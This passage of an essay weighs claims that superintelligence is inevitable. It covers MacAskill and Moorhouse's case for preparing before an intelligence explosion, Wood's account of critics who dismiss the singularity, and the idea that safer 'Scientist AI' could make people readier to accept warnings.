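Both groups meant adaptation when they spoke of being ready. According to *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, people often call AI inevitable to argue that others must adopt it, or must adapt to developments that are still speculative. A hospital can prepare its staff to use AI without asking whether to use it at all, or who should decide how it develops. Belief in inevitability may therefore encourage people to adapt to AI while discouraging them from trying to steer it.

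The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, want much more than adaptation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends last until AI effort matches the human total.

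To show what such speed would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Since people would not think any faster, it would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison leaves out help from AI advisers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to be useful but not sufficient.

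MacAskill and Moorhouse direct the argument at people who already expect superintelligence. Many of those people think that if researchers can make AI do what its makers intend, AI will solve every other problem, and that otherwise all is lost. This view leads people to neglect everything except that one technical task. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does. Some measures also have to be taken before then, because they depend on slow institutions or on people not yet knowing who will be powerful. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone has won it.

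In the formula, waiting reduces d. If a preparation raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 points when people start it now but by only 3 points once an intelligence explosion has begun, its value falls from 70 to 7. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help groups make decisions, removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI, and working out early what rights digital minds should have. Some of these would be useful even without a singularity, which lowers their real cost.

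None of this requires the singularity to be inevitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of a "serious chance" that AI far smarter than people will arrive within a decade, and with the numbers in the table, any chance above 20 percent would be enough. Their example is good evidence that taking the singularity seriously leads to preparation, but not that being certain of it does.

Confident dismissal leads to complacency more directly, because it sets p at zero. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood describes critics who notice enthusiasts' exaggerations and conclude they can ignore the subject. Some say people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. Others say humanity survived printing and the steam engine and will survive this too. He suspects that fear of human extinction drives some critics to argue this way, much as More suspected that hope of salvation drove some believers. Both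 suspicions could be right about particular people without showing whether there will be a singularity.

Allowing for the possibility of error can change whether a doubter should prepare. For somebody who gives the singularity a 1 percent chance, the preparation in the table is worthwhile only if V is above 20,000. If allowing for a flawed argument raises that chance to roughly 11 percent, the preparation is worthwhile once V is above about 1,850. A doubter who has made that allowance and still finds the stakes too low, or the preparation useless, is not being complacent.

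Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, argues that warnings can also fail, because people who hear only about danger and sacrifice turn to avoidance and self-deception. He compares this with climate change, where some people looked for faults in the science when the only remedy offered was to give up cheap energy. Once clean energy was cheap, it became easier to accept that the danger was real. He hopes that safer kinds of AI, such as the "Scientist AI" favoured by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, could have the same effect. Scientist AI would help people understand the world without pursuing aims of its own.

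If Wood is right, the way to get people to prepare is to raise their estimate of d by showing them something that would work. He admits that the comparison oversimplifies and that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw. Solar panels also had to become cheap before most people would buy them. Similarly, safer AI would have to do most of what customers want from dangerous AI, or competitors would still have the reason Vinge described in 1993 to build the dangerous kind.
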